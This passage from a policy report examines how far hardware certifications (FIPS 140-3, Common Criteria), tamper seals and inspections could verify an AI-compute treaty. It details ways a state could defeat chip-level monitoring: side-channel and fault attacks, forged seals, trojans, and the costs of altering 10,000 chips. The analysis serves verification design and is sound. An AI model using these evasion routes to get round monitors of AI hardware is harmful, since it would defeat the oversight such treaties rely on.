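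This exclusion keeps the test simple and repeatable. A laboratory can't try every possible repair, and a burglar in an office probably wouldn't have time for one. A state would have the time, and could practise on spare seals until its repairs fooled its own inspectors. The numbered seals at Levels 3 and 4 make it harder to substitute an ordinary spare, because the replacement has to carry the right number, but they don't stop a state from repairing the original.

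### Side-channel tests without an approved standard to pass

FIPS 140-3 has a separate area for non-invasive attacks, including side-channel attacks. According to atsec, one difference from FIPS 140-2 is additional testing of defences against these attacks at Levels 3 and 4. But NIST doesn't appear to have approved any measure that a module has to meet.

ISO/IEC (2024) published a second edition of ISO/IEC 17825, a standard that describes how to test modules at Levels 3 and 4 for side channels. Saarinen, a cryptographer at PQShield, expects FIPS 140-3 to adopt the standard's methods, which are based on a technique called Test Vector Leakage Assessment.

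In a common version of this technique, a tester makes the module process the same input many times and random inputs many times, and records its power use each time. If power use doesn't depend on the data, the two averages should match at every moment of the calculation. The tester compares them using

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ √(*s*₁² ÷ *n*₁ + *s*₂² ÷ *n*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average power in each group, *s*₁ and *s*₂ the spread of the measurements, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ their number. Testers usually treat a value of *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign of leakage.

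The result depends on how many measurements the tester takes. With 10,000 in each group, the test can typically detect a difference between the two averages equal to about 6% of the spread, and with 10 million it can detect one about 32 times smaller. A module could therefore pass in a laboratory that took 10,000 measurements and still leak enough to help an attacker who took 10 million. If the module signed a thousand messages a second, collecting one group of 10 million would take less than three hours.

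A designer can limit this by making the block sign less often. If a verification block signed one report a minute, 10 million signatures would take 19 years. But the limit would have to withstand tampering, since a Prover might restart the chip repeatedly or reset its clock to get more signatures.

NIST has set aside a document for the official measure, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer 2020), which is its replacement for the part of ISO/IEC 19790 that lists approved measures. NIST published a draft revision in August 2021 (Schaffer 2021). According to a note added to the draft in January 2025, work on it is continuing, and NIST's list of standards still showed it as a draft in November 2025.

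NIST's guidance puts defences against side channels under a different heading, "mitigation of other attacks", until NIST approves a measure. NIST issued this guidance, section 12.A, in May 2021 and has logged no change to it since. According to atsec's (2019) summary of the international standard, below Level 4 this heading requires the maker to describe defences against attacks for which no testable requirements exist. At Level 4, the description must also include testable requirements.

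Some makers surely have good side-channel protection and describe it in the module's public documents, but a Level 3 certificate alone isn't evidence that a Prover couldn't learn the signing key by measuring the chip's power use. At Level 4, a Verifier would have to read which defences the maker listed and how the laboratory tested them.

### The people the standard trusts

ISO/IEC 19790 is meant for locations ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected one, so it covers attackers who can reach the module. But the organisation that operates the module is also the one that wants it to stay secure.

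*Applying Tamper-Evident Seals to the Cryptographic Module*, a guide from the network equipment maker Juniper, describes a device that meets the Level 2 physical requirements. The device has a steel and aluminium case with no ventilation holes or gaps that would expose the parts inside. Seals show whether someone has opened the case, but Juniper doesn't install them at the factory, so the operator has to apply and check them. This suits a bank, which has good reason to apply the seals properly and report a broken one. In an agreement, the operator would be the Prover, so it would be checking the seals for signs of its own tampering.

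Level 1 also lets a module's operator erase the keys by following a written procedure. Higher levels require the module to erase them itself, which is the only arrangement that would make sense for a Prover.

The standard also relies on information from the maker, which testers check. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate the testing, divides the checks into reviewing the maker's documents, inspecting source code, and operating or physically testing the module. The project excludes the physical tests, which still need people. Schaffer puts the burden of proof on the maker to show that erased keys can't be recovered, and tells the tester to demand more information if any part of the maker's explanation is unclear.

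These checks can find mistakes and some false claims, but they are poorly suited to finding hardware trojans. None of the tools on NIST's list could compare a finished chip's transistors with its layout. If a foundry altered the doping in the random number generator, the documents and source code would still describe the unaltered circuit, and the module could pass its functional tests.

NIST's April 2026 guidance strongly recommends evaluating physical noise sources, the circuits that supply randomness, under several operating conditions, and requires this after December 31, 2026. This should help against a Prover who heats or cools a chip to make its random numbers predictable, but it probably wouldn't expose Becker and colleagues' doping trojan, whose output still looks random.

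### What the sensors protect

The standard's physical defences mainly protect keys and other secrets used for security. A module that detects tampering can usually just erase these secrets, because a thief who opens a bank's coprocessor, for example, gains very little without the keys.

A verification block has to protect its operation count as well as its key, because its reports are useful only if the count is correct. The count may come from circuits elsewhere on the chip. NIST's guidance lets a maker validate a cryptographic circuit that is only part of a chip, which NIST calls a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. A maker could therefore validate a verification block without submitting the whole AI chip. But the certificate would cover only the circuits inside the subsystem's boundary, which might exclude those that count operations.

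If the boundary included the key, the signing circuit and the register that stores the count, but left out the wire from the arithmetic units, a Prover could cut that wire and falsify every report without contradicting the certificate.

Drawing the boundary around the entire chip would solve this problem, but the laboratory would have to examine a far larger design, and the maker would have to get revised chips through the program more often. A compromise boundary would include the block and every counter and connection it relies on. The parties would have to specify that boundary themselves, since FIPS 140-3 leaves the choice to the maker.

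### From one tested sample to a fleet

A certificate covers a design, but a Verifier needs to trust thousands of individual chips. Laboratories test samples, and the program's rules let them repeat fewer tests for similar products. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* says that a maker can sometimes list several hardware modules on one certificate, depending on the type of technology and how the modules differ. The manual requires the relevant tests on at least one configuration of one module after a change that doesn't affect security. In September 2025, NIST added guidance on reusing evidence from earlier physical tests.

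This saves money and does little harm if the products really are alike. But a small sample can't show how often manufacturing defects occur. Suppose 5% of enclosures have a gap in the mesh that lets a needle through undetected. A laboratory that tests three units has an 86% chance (0.95³) of seeing no defective ones. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with one enclosure each, about 5,000 would have the gap, and a Prover could take its time searching for them.

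Testing more units would help a laboratory find random defects. To have a 95% chance of finding a defect that affects 5% of units, it would need to test 59. It would still learn little about a class break that its testers hadn't thought of.

The tests for these levels also don't estimate either cost in the cost model, the attacker's fixed cost *F* or the cost per chip *c*. If a Level 4 enclosure cost $5 million to defeat the first time and $200 each time after that, a state could open 10,000 of them for $7 million. The enclosure's certificate would be just as valid as one for an enclosure that cost $50,000 to open every time.

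### The end of FIPS 140-2, and what an AI chip's certificate would cover

NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list on September 21, 2026. According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, federal agencies should not use modules with historical status for new business, but existing systems can keep using them.

A device that earned Level 4 under FIPS 140-2 still has the same mesh and sensors, so the change doesn't weaken its enclosure. But a Verifier reading an older certificate should remember that FIPS 140-2 had no separate area for non-invasive attacks and lacked the new Level 4 requirement for fault protection.

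Keyfactor, which sells security software and benefits if customers hurry, says a new validation takes 18 to 30 months. A new generation of AI hardware may arrive every two years, so a chip submitted at launch could have a successor on sale before its certificate arrived. A normal certificate lasts five years. To shorten the queue, NIST also grants two-year interim validations, for which it relies more on the laboratory's work and checks less itself.

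AMD's Versal ACAP is one chip going through this process. It combines a reconfigurable FPGA with conventional processors, and AMD sells some versions for AI work. As of November 28, 2026, it had been on NIST's list of modules under test for more than 15 months, since August 19, 2025. When the laboratory submits its test report, a module moves to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, and review begins once the laboratory has paid a fee and staff are available.

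The Versal's entry isn't a certificate, and the list doesn't give the security level AMD is seeking. AMD might be aiming for a level that requires only production-grade parts, or for one that requires sensors and key erasure. The entry therefore provides no evidence yet of how well the chip would withstand a physical attack.

If Nvidia or AMD announces that one of its AI accelerators is validated, the most useful details will be the physical security level and which parts of the accelerator are inside the boundary. A Level 1 certificate for an encryption circuit would show that the circuit performs approved cryptography correctly, which a Verifier would want, but Level 1 requires no defence against a Prover who opens the package. Even a higher level would protect only the parts inside the boundary, which might not include the circuits that count operations.

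## Common Criteria ratings and the gap to a treaty standard

Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products, tests resistance to attack more thoroughly than FIPS 140-3 does. Its laboratories try to break a product and score how much effort a real attacker would need. Makers of the chips in bank cards and passports use it widely. They face a problem similar to a Verifier's, because a dishonest cardholder can study the card at home for as long as necessary.

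The maker lists the security claims it wants tested, often using a protection profile, which is a standard set of requirements for one type of product. An accredited laboratory tests the product against these claims. A public certification body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, then decides whether to issue a certificate.

Makers usually advertise an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which mainly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product and its development. A plus sign means the product also meets some requirements above its level. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, measures resistance to attack from 1 to 5, so a Verifier would learn more from a chip's AVA_VAN number than from its EAL.

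### How laboratories score an attack

*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes the method for chips. It closely follows an earlier European text of the same title from the Joint Interpretation Library (2024).

Each attack gets two sets of points, one for developing the attack and showing that it works, and one for repeating it on another chip, assuming a different attacker follows written instructions. These correspond roughly to the fixed cost *F* and the cost per chip *c* in the cost model.

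The laboratory scores six factors. The first two are the time and expertise the attack requires. Knowledge of the design adds more points if the maker guards the information closely, and the score for access depends on how many sample chips the attacker needs. Equipment is "standard" if it costs up to €10,000, "specialised" up to €200,000 and "bespoke" above that. The last factor is open samples, which are chips on which the laboratory can run its own test software or bypass some protections. Using them adds points because an ordinary attacker would have trouble getting them.

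Thiebeauld (2015) scored an attack that extracts an encryption key from a security chip by statistically analyzing side-channel measurements. The points are the same in ENISA's 2025 tables.

| Factor | Possible points (developing / repeating) | Developing this attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–6 / 0–10 | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | 0–7 / 0–6 | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
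| Knowledge of the design | 0–9 / 0–5 | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access to chips | 0–3 / 0–6 | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | 0–7 / 0–8 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | 0–9 / not allowed | None: 0 | Not allowed |
| Total | | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26. To pass AVA_VAN.5, a chip must have no practical attack that scores below 31, so this chip would fail. It could still pass AVA_VAN.4, where the threshold is 25. A chip can therefore earn the highest rating even if the laboratory knows how to break it, as long as the attack scores at least 31.

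### What 31 points would mean to a state

Six of the 26 points in Thiebeauld's example come from secret design information. If the design were public, the score would fall to 20, enough to resist only attackers with "basic" potential. A state that helped design the chip would already have this information, so any rating that depends on secrecy would overstate how well the chip resists a Prover.

The scale also stops distinguishing between attackers at about the point where a state's advantages begin. Instruments costing €250,000 and €25 million both count as bespoke. For a product made in the millions, ENISA treats an attack as "not practical" if the attacker would need 2,000 or more samples to develop it, and the chip then gets the highest rating. But 2,000 H100s would cost about $60 million, which an operation with a $1 billion budget could afford.

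ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch to take about three person-months. RAND's second-highest category of attacker, with 100 people for a year, has 400 times as much labour. This comparison somewhat understates what testing laboratories can do, because the chip's maker helps them and they don't have to finish every attack. If a test reveals part of a key, they can estimate how long finding the rest would take. Even so, three person-months leaves little time to invent new attacks.

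A bigger problem for a treaty is that the method adds the two sets of points without considering how many chips the attacker wants to alter. Suppose a laboratory finds two attacks that both score 32:

- The first takes several specialists, secret design information, over 100 chips and more than a month to develop (28 points). After that, a technician with ordinary equipment can repeat it in less than an hour (4 points).
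- The second takes one expert less than a month to develop with a bespoke instrument, fewer than 30 chips and some restricted information (16 points). Each repetition then occupies an expert and the instrument for between a week and a month (16 points).

The first attack would take less than 10,000 hours of work to alter 10,000 chips, or about a year for five technicians. The second would take at least 190 years of instrument time to alter as many. Either chip could pass AVA_VAN.5, but only the second would offer much protection against large-scale cheating.

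The method does account for one kind of class break. If developing an attack reveals a master key shared by every chip, the laboratory gives no points for repeating the attack. This lowers the score and makes the product more likely to fail.

For sealed enclosures like FlexHEG's, the closest equivalent is the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023). It adds a factor for the attacker's window of opportunity, which makes sense for a payment terminal in a busy shop but wouldn't limit a Prover.

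### Certified products that later failed

Since 2017, researchers have published three major attacks on certified security chips.

| | ROCA | TPM-FAIL | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2017 | November 2019 | September 2024 |
| What failed | Infineon's code for generating RSA keys | Signing on an STMicroelectronics chip | Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures |
| Certification | EAL 5+ and FIPS 140-2 | EAL 4+ | AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 |
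| Time undetected | At least five years | Not reported | 14 years |
| What the attacker needs | The public key | Timings of about 40,000 signatures | A few minutes with the device and about €10,000 of equipment |

ROCA is the easiest to carry out in secret, because the attacker never touches the chip. An RSA key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and its security depends on nobody being able to recover them. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that Infineon's code chose only primes of the form

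*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a known number and only *k* and *a* vary. This left far fewer possibilities. For a 512-bit key, the number of possible primes fell from about 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁹⁹. Breaking a 2048-bit key, the usual size at the time, would take one processor core 50 years on average, but an attacker can divide the work among many cores. The flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices.

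If verification blocks had used these keys, a Prover could have calculated its chips' secret keys from the Verifier's list of public keys. Each chip's key would take fifty years on one core, or 438,000 core-hours, which would cost about $9,000 at an assumed two cents per core-hour. Calculating 10,000 keys would cost about $88 million and leave no trace on the chips.

TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK exploit a weakness of elliptic-curve signatures. To sign a message with fingerprint *h*, a chip with secret key *d* chooses a new secret number *k*, calculates a number *r* from it, and then calculates

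*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*)

using arithmetic modulo a large public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to find the secret key, *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*). Learning a few digits of *k* from each of many signatures can also be enough.

*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) studied Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), chips that store a computer's keys and sign attestations. One TPM, made by STMicroelectronics, signed slightly faster when the secret random number used in each signature began with zeros. The researchers timed fewer than 40,000 signatures over 80 minutes and recovered the chip's secret key. The protection profile for TPMs requires protection against timing attacks, so the Common Criteria evaluation should have caught this flaw. STMicroelectronics later supplied a new version that resisted the attack.

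*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a leak in the step that calculates *k*⁻¹, which Roche observed through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Roche worked out Infineon's method on a smartcard that let users load their own keys, then attacked a YubiKey, a popular login device with a similar chip. The project took two years, with long breaks. An attacker who already knows the method needs only a few minutes of measurements and up to a day of calculation for each key. At ten minutes a chip, one workstation could take the measurements for 10,000 chips in about 1,700 hours.

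On ENISA's tables, the EUCLEAK attack scores roughly 24, with 15 points for developing it and 9 for repeating it. If a laboratory had found the attack, the chips would have failed both AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. But laboratories missed it in about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it was less than 2% (0.95⁸⁰). Either each evaluation's chance was much smaller, or the evaluations missed the flaw for a common reason. A common reason is plausible, because Common Criteria lets a laboratory testing a new product rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside it.

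These cases don't provide a failure rate for certified products, since nobody knows how many other flaws are undiscovered or secret. All three flaws were in the cryptographic calculations, so they also don't show that the chips' meshes and sensors failed. Roche still advises people to keep using an affected device rather than switch to one without a security chip, which is sensible when the threat is a thief who wants one login. A Verifier should be more worried, because a state that found such a flaw would have strong reason to keep it secret.

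It's unclear whether the laboratories could see source code. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon's RSA code was available for certification only in compiled form, but Roche writes that laboratories have access to source code during evaluations. The practice may have changed or vary by product, so an agreement would need to explicitly require access to source code.

### Military protection against state attackers

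The US Defense Department already has to protect equipment from foreign states with advanced laboratories. Its anti-tamper programme covers critical technology in weapons that an enemy might capture, recover from a crash or obtain through exports. According to the department's public directive, the programme aims to prevent or delay exploitation of this technology, which is a more modest goal than making a weapon tamper-proof.

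Delaying an attacker can be enough to protect a weapon, because its secrets lose value as newer designs replace it. In an agreement on AI, a two-year delay would help only if the Verifier detected the tampering in that time or the chip left service.

The department publishes its general policy and names who is responsible for carrying it out, but it restricts the detailed technical criteria and test results. Although this secrecy forces an attacker to spend time finding out how the protection works, it would work poorly in a treaty. If the United States certified a verification block under secret criteria, China could not check whether the criteria were strict or whether the block contained an American backdoor. Sharing the criteria would solve this problem, but could help China defeat the protection in American weapons.

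Each state could instead test the block using its own secret methods and tell the other only whether it accepts the design. However, each state is both Verifier and Prover, so one that finds a flaw could either report it to stop its rival from cheating or hide it and use it to cheat on its own chips. A simple exchange of acceptances wouldn't reveal whether a state had hidden a flaw.

### Where both standards fall short

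AVA_VAN.5 is generally closer than FIPS 140-3 to what a treaty needs, particularly for attacks on the silicon, though FIPS 140-3 has clearer requirements for enclosures. The AVA_VAN.5 entries in the table refer to the method for smartcards.

| Threat | FIPS 140-3 Levels 3 and 4 | AVA_VAN.5 | Treaty need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged seals | Numbered seals, but tests exclude repairs with new paint or glue | Scores the effort of removing a package, not of forging a seal | Seals that a state can't repair or copy unnoticed |
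| Probing and editing | Hard case at Level 3 and sensors all around at Level 4, but no chip-editing tools on NIST's list | Covers attacks with microprobes and FIBs | Tests with a state's equipment, including the cost and traces of each edit |
| Faults | Protection against induced faults required only at Level 4 | Covers disturbances by voltage, light and other means | Tests that assume unlimited attempts on spare chips |
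| Side channels | No approved measure to pass | Covers attempts to extract keys | Repeated tests as methods improve, and limits on how often the chip signs |
| Trojans | Review of documents and source code | Checks security at design and production sites, but trusts the maker | Comparison of randomly chosen chips with an open design |
| The owner as attacker | Relies on an honest operator | Assumes an attacker who can buy and study chips, but not one who made them | An attacker who owns the chips and may have helped to make them |
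| Attacks on whole fleets | No cost estimate | Scores development and repetition, but ignores the number of chips | Total cost and risk of detection for 10,000 chips |

The trojan row shows how much Common Criteria relies on the chip's maker. ENISA counts a subcontractor that makes the masks as part of the developer's organisation, and evaluators check how well that organisation protects sensitive information. These checks help stop an outsider from stealing the design, but they wouldn't stop a mask maker under a Prover's control from changing it.

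ENISA's examples of fault attacks include disturbing a chip's power supply so that a counter returns to an earlier value. A Prover could use such an attack on a verification block to hide a week of heavy computing, so laboratories that test smartcards already have some of the experience a treaty evaluation would need.

### What a treaty evaluation would have to add

Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by NIST could try to break proposed verification designs. For a treaty, each state would want its own team, with a budget closer to a real attacker's. If each side spent $10 million, the budget of RAND's second-highest attacker category, the total would be less than 0.1% of the $30 billion price of a million H100s. A $1 billion test would cost about 3% of that price, which might be acceptable if several generations of chips used the same block.

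To check whether the teams were reporting what they found, the parties could have a neutral group secretly add flaws to some test designs. A team that reported 18 of 20 planted flaws would be more credible than one that reported five. But this would work only if the team couldn't tell planted flaws from genuine ones, since otherwise it could report only the planted ones.

**Open designs.** Testers should assume that the attacker has the layout, the source code and chips with their protections switched off. Under ENISA's method, this assumption would remove the points for secret knowledge and open samples, so designers would have to make up the difference with stronger protection. Publishing the design also lets more people look for mistakes like ROCA, but they may not find them, and a state that finds one first can keep it secret.

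**Manufacturing checks.** The evaluation would have to produce reference images of the block and its connections, and a tested method for comparing manufactured chips with them. The testers should also report how often the method detects a change, because inspectors need this rate, *q*, to decide how many chips to sample.

**Fleet-level cost estimates.** For each successful attack, the testers should estimate the cost of development, the cost and time per chip, the share of chips ruined and the evidence left behind. They could then compare attacks in a way that a single score doesn't allow:

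| Invented attack | Development | Per chip | Chips ruined | Cost of 10,000 altered chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault | $5 million | $200 | None | $7 million |
| Circuit edit | $2 million | $20,000 | One in three | $452 million |

The second total includes 15,000 attempts at $20,000 each and 5,000 ruined chips at $30,000 each. That attack would also leave the Prover with 5,000 missing or broken chips to explain. In this example, the voltage fault is by far the bigger threat to the agreement, although it costs more than twice as much to develop.

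Attacks keep improving after a chip is certified. Under ENISA's method, once certification bodies decide that an attack has become established, laboratories stop giving points for the work of inventing it, so the same chip can score lower in a later evaluation. Moghimi and colleagues recommend a continuously evolving evaluation process for this reason.

The agreement should also specify in advance what the Verifier will do if re-testing finds a flaw. After Roche reported EUCLEAK in April 2024, Infineon had a working fix within about three months, but owners can't update most of the affected chips. A Verifier in that position might no longer be able to trust the signatures of a million chips. Replacing them all could take years, and shutting them down would punish an honest Prover for a designer's mistake. The Verifier could instead, for example, inspect more chips and rely more on power meters.

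Designers could make such a failure less damaging by giving each verification block two signature methods written by separate teams. A block that required both signatures on every report would stay trustworthy if only one method failed, provided the two methods used separate keys. Roche suggests that owners of affected devices avoid elliptic-curve signatures where the device offers an alternative.

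### Whether AI hardware should have its own standard

O'Gara and colleagues propose FIPS-style standards for AI hardware, with routine audits to check compliance. They would start from something like Levels 3 and 4 and add requirements for side channels and high-performance chips. They think the audits would further reassure governments and operators, alongside several layers of physical protection and mathematical proofs for the most critical software.

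A common standard for AI chips would be useful because they have to survive heat, power swings and years of continuous use, which the makers of small security devices rarely have to consider. It would also give chip companies a definite target and let buyers compare products, and it could require the certified module to include the operation counter.

A standard would also force companies to test components they designed for other purposes. O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing secure memories, counters and clocks would become much more attractive targets if an agreement depended on them. For example, Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers start by testing some protections on FPGAs if chip companies won't cooperate.

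The main objection is that a certificate may create false confidence. Roche writes that people often consider certified security chips inviolable, though independent researchers have broken several. A Verifier who made the same mistake might inspect fewer chips. If a Prover had altered 1% of its fleet, and inspection detected every altered chip it examined, cutting the sample from 300 chips to 50 would reduce the chance of detection from 95% to about 40%. The certificate would then make cheating easier, unless the certified protection made up for the lost inspections.

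This objection is more persuasive against a pass or a level from 1 to 5 than against testing itself. A certificate could instead give the estimated cost of the cheapest known attack on 10,000 chips, the evidence it would leave and the date of the last test. It could also expire unless both sides' testers renewed it. Publishing the cost would help a Prover budget for the attack, but the Prover's own testers would already know the figure.

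## Tamper evidence and inspection in place of tamper-proof chips

Nobody has yet demonstrated an AI chip or enclosure that can prevent a state from tampering with it, but a treaty may not need one. The near-certainty that inspectors would discover tampering may be enough to deter a state that wants to stay in the agreement.

CNAS calls tamper-evident chips a promising and relatively feasible next step, and thinks they could be secure enough wherever inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Full tamper-proofing would come later and make inspections less necessary. Ansari wants hardware that would cost companies and non-state groups more to defeat than to comply with. Against states, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence for someone to find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful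 purposes.

Cost is another reason to prefer tamper evidence and inspection. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion, whereas inspectors could put seals on servers that states already own.

The argument has four premises:

1. Tampering leaves a trace.
2. Inspectors reach the chip while the trace is still there.
3. They recognise the trace.
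4. They find it early enough for the other side to respond.

All four conditions must hold for inspectors to catch the tampering in time. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, inspectors would have about a 41% chance of catching it in time (0.8⁴).

### Which attacks leave a trace

A circuit edit permanently changes the silicon, but laser probing leaves almost no trace, and a Prover can remove a memory interposer before inspectors arrive. If a trojan was built in at the factory, inspectors have no later change to find.

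Designers therefore can't count on the chip itself to record every attack. They have to add something that will, such as a sealed enclosure around the server. A Prover with a laser would have to open the enclosure first, which would leave evidence on it even if the chip looked untouched. This makes the first premise much more plausible, but only if the Prover can't open and reclose the enclosure unnoticed.

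### How Los Alamos defeated 244 seals

A seal can show that someone has been inside, but it can't keep them out. An attacker defeats it by opening and resealing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without an inspector noticing. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent 15 years trying to defeat seals. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team defeated all 244 of the seals it studied most closely, using tools and supplies that almost anyone could get.

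| Fastest attack on each seal | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

In the cost model, the fixed cost *F* and the cost per seal *c* are both trivial. If each eight-chip server had one such seal, a Prover would have to defeat 1,250 seals to access 10,000 chips. One practised person working at the average speed could do that in about 29 hours.

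Expensive seals took little longer to defeat, with each extra dollar in price adding only 0.3 seconds. At least 20 of the designs the Los Alamos team studied were in use for nuclear purposes somewhere in the world, according to *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005).

These results are less certain than they look, because the team confirmed only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. For 34%, it had no user or application to test against and relied on its own judgment. But the team limited itself to simple methods, and a state would have far better equipment.

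Some attacks may be undetectable even in a laboratory. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, report that their team knew of no method or technology that could reveal about 15% of 289 successful attacks. They also write that defeating a seal mainly means fooling people. One way is to set off false alarms until the guards stop responding. A Prover could break seals on untouched servers, blame careless technicians, and wait for inspectors to get used to it.

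Better seals and procedures would help. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, usually changes in how people install and inspect the seals. However, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports that users almost never make such changes.

### Seals that erase a secret

The Los Alamos team thinks ordinary seals have a basic design flaw. An opened seal has to preserve the evidence until an inspector comes, which gives the attacker time to hide the damage or make a fresh copy. The team instead proposes storing a secret in the seal at the start and having the seal erase it when opened. An inspector who finds the secret intact knows that nobody has opened the seal. A counterfeit doesn't help because the attacker doesn't know which secret to put in it.

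The Time Trap is a prototype built from less than $8 of parts. When someone opens the container, the device displays the time and a secret number for that minute, then erases the numbers for all later times. Inspectors check that the time matches their own arrival and that the number is right. Headquarters can also withhold the right number from its inspectors and ask them to report the one displayed, which proves that they checked the seal.

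A state might still defeat this design by using the same side-channel, fault and laser attacks that work on chips to read the secret before the seal erases it. Like a sealed enclosure, the seal is only as reliable as its sensors. Its one advantage over a verification block is that it can be very small and simple.

Seals are also vulnerable because the host's own staff often install or remove them while inspectors watch. Johnston and colleagues warn that the staff could leave a seal partly open or swap it by sleight of hand. They suggest surprise inspections and keeping the used seal parts for examination. In an AI agreement, the Verifier's inspectors should install the seals themselves if the Prover will let them touch the servers.

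### The seals that nuclear inspectors use now

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals of all kinds in 2021. Its standard seal since the 1960s has been a copper and brass cap that closes a loop of wire. The identifying marks are inside the cap, so an inspector has to cut the wire and take the seal back to Vienna to have it checked. The IAEA has developed a replacement made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts. Inspectors can check it for tampering on the spot, using a handheld reader and reference photographs. The agency planned to expand the new seal's use from 2023.

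Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, write that the agency had to consider cost, ease of use and whether its partners would accept the seal for joint use, as well as security. The Los Alamos results are older than this seal, so they don't show how well it would resist attack. An AI agreement could borrow the etched patterns and on-site readers, but each side would want its own laboratory to try forging the seals first.

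### Measuring devices that both sides can trust

Nuclear negotiators have long faced a problem much like the one with verification blocks. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before a state dismantles it, but a full radiation measurement would reveal how the weapon works. Engineers have therefore built information barriers, devices that take the measurement and show only a pass or a fail. The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that the host can't control the result. Alexander Glaser told Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who builds the device and controls the site "can design a machine that always gives you a green light."

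*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews about thirty years of attempts. American researchers built a system with five computers for an initiative between the United States, Russia and the IAEA, and a later version ran on Windows XP. Britain and Norway together designed a simpler device, with published software and circuit diagrams. None of these systems satisfied both requirements, because neither side could rule out a hidden function in the electronics.

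Kütt and Glaser's solution was a 1970s processor, the MOS 6502, in an Apple IIe computer. The processor has 4,237 transistors, about a tenth as many as one of Petrie's security blocks, and hobbyists have photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit. It is also too slow to run much extra software unnoticed. Most importantly, the chip was made before anyone had designed the warhead inspections, so its makers are very unlikely to have built in a way to cheat on them.

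The device counts gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 12 ranges. It then compares the count in each range, *M*ᵢ, with the count from a reference object, *T*ᵢ, by calculating

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² ÷ *T*ᵢ

A small result means that the objects match. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the reference and added a weak caesium source to imitate a false warhead. They measured each setup 150 times, taking two to three minutes per measurement, and the results clearly differed between the two.

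Kütt and Glaser didn't test the device on a real warhead, and they still needed a way to confirm that a particular 6502 was genuine. A manufacturer still makes the chip, so a host could order altered ones today. To check that a chip is genuine, they suggest X-ray microscopy or proof of its age.

The 6502 is too slow to monitor AI training. It runs at 1 MHz and handles one byte at a time, so it could take in at most about a megabyte a second. Baker and colleagues estimate that a network tap on an AI server would have to process around 100 gigabytes a second, 100,000 times as much. But an old processor could log readings from a power meter or check a seal's secret number. For faster tasks, the parties could buy ordinary chips made before anyone proposed AI verification, though these would be harder to examine than a 6502.

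### Whether inspectors will reach the chips

Inspectors could reach a large number of chips by visiting relatively few sites, because large training runs need chips in large groups. A million chips might fill only ten or twenty large data centres. If those chips were in 125,000 sealed servers and each seal took five minutes to check, checking every seal once would take one inspector about 1,300 eight-hour days. For comparison, IAEA inspectors visited upwards of 1,300 sites in 2024 and made over 3,000 inspections there (IAEA, 2025). The year before, they spent more than 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

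A Prover could use any delay before an inspection to replace altered chips with clean ones. If each swap took ten minutes, 100 technicians could replace 10,000 chips in about 17 hours, so even a day's notice might give the Prover enough time. But the Prover would need 10,000 clean spares, worth about $300 million, and a chip registry should make it hard to keep that many in reserve unnoticed.

A state can also refuse entry altogether. In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran in a letter that without declarations and access it couldn't conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. The IAEA told its board in June that it had stopped all inspections in the country in February (IAEA, 2026). According to a resolution text from the board, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched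 uranium for nearly a year, far longer than standard practice allows (IAEA, 2026). In that time, 10,000 AI chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

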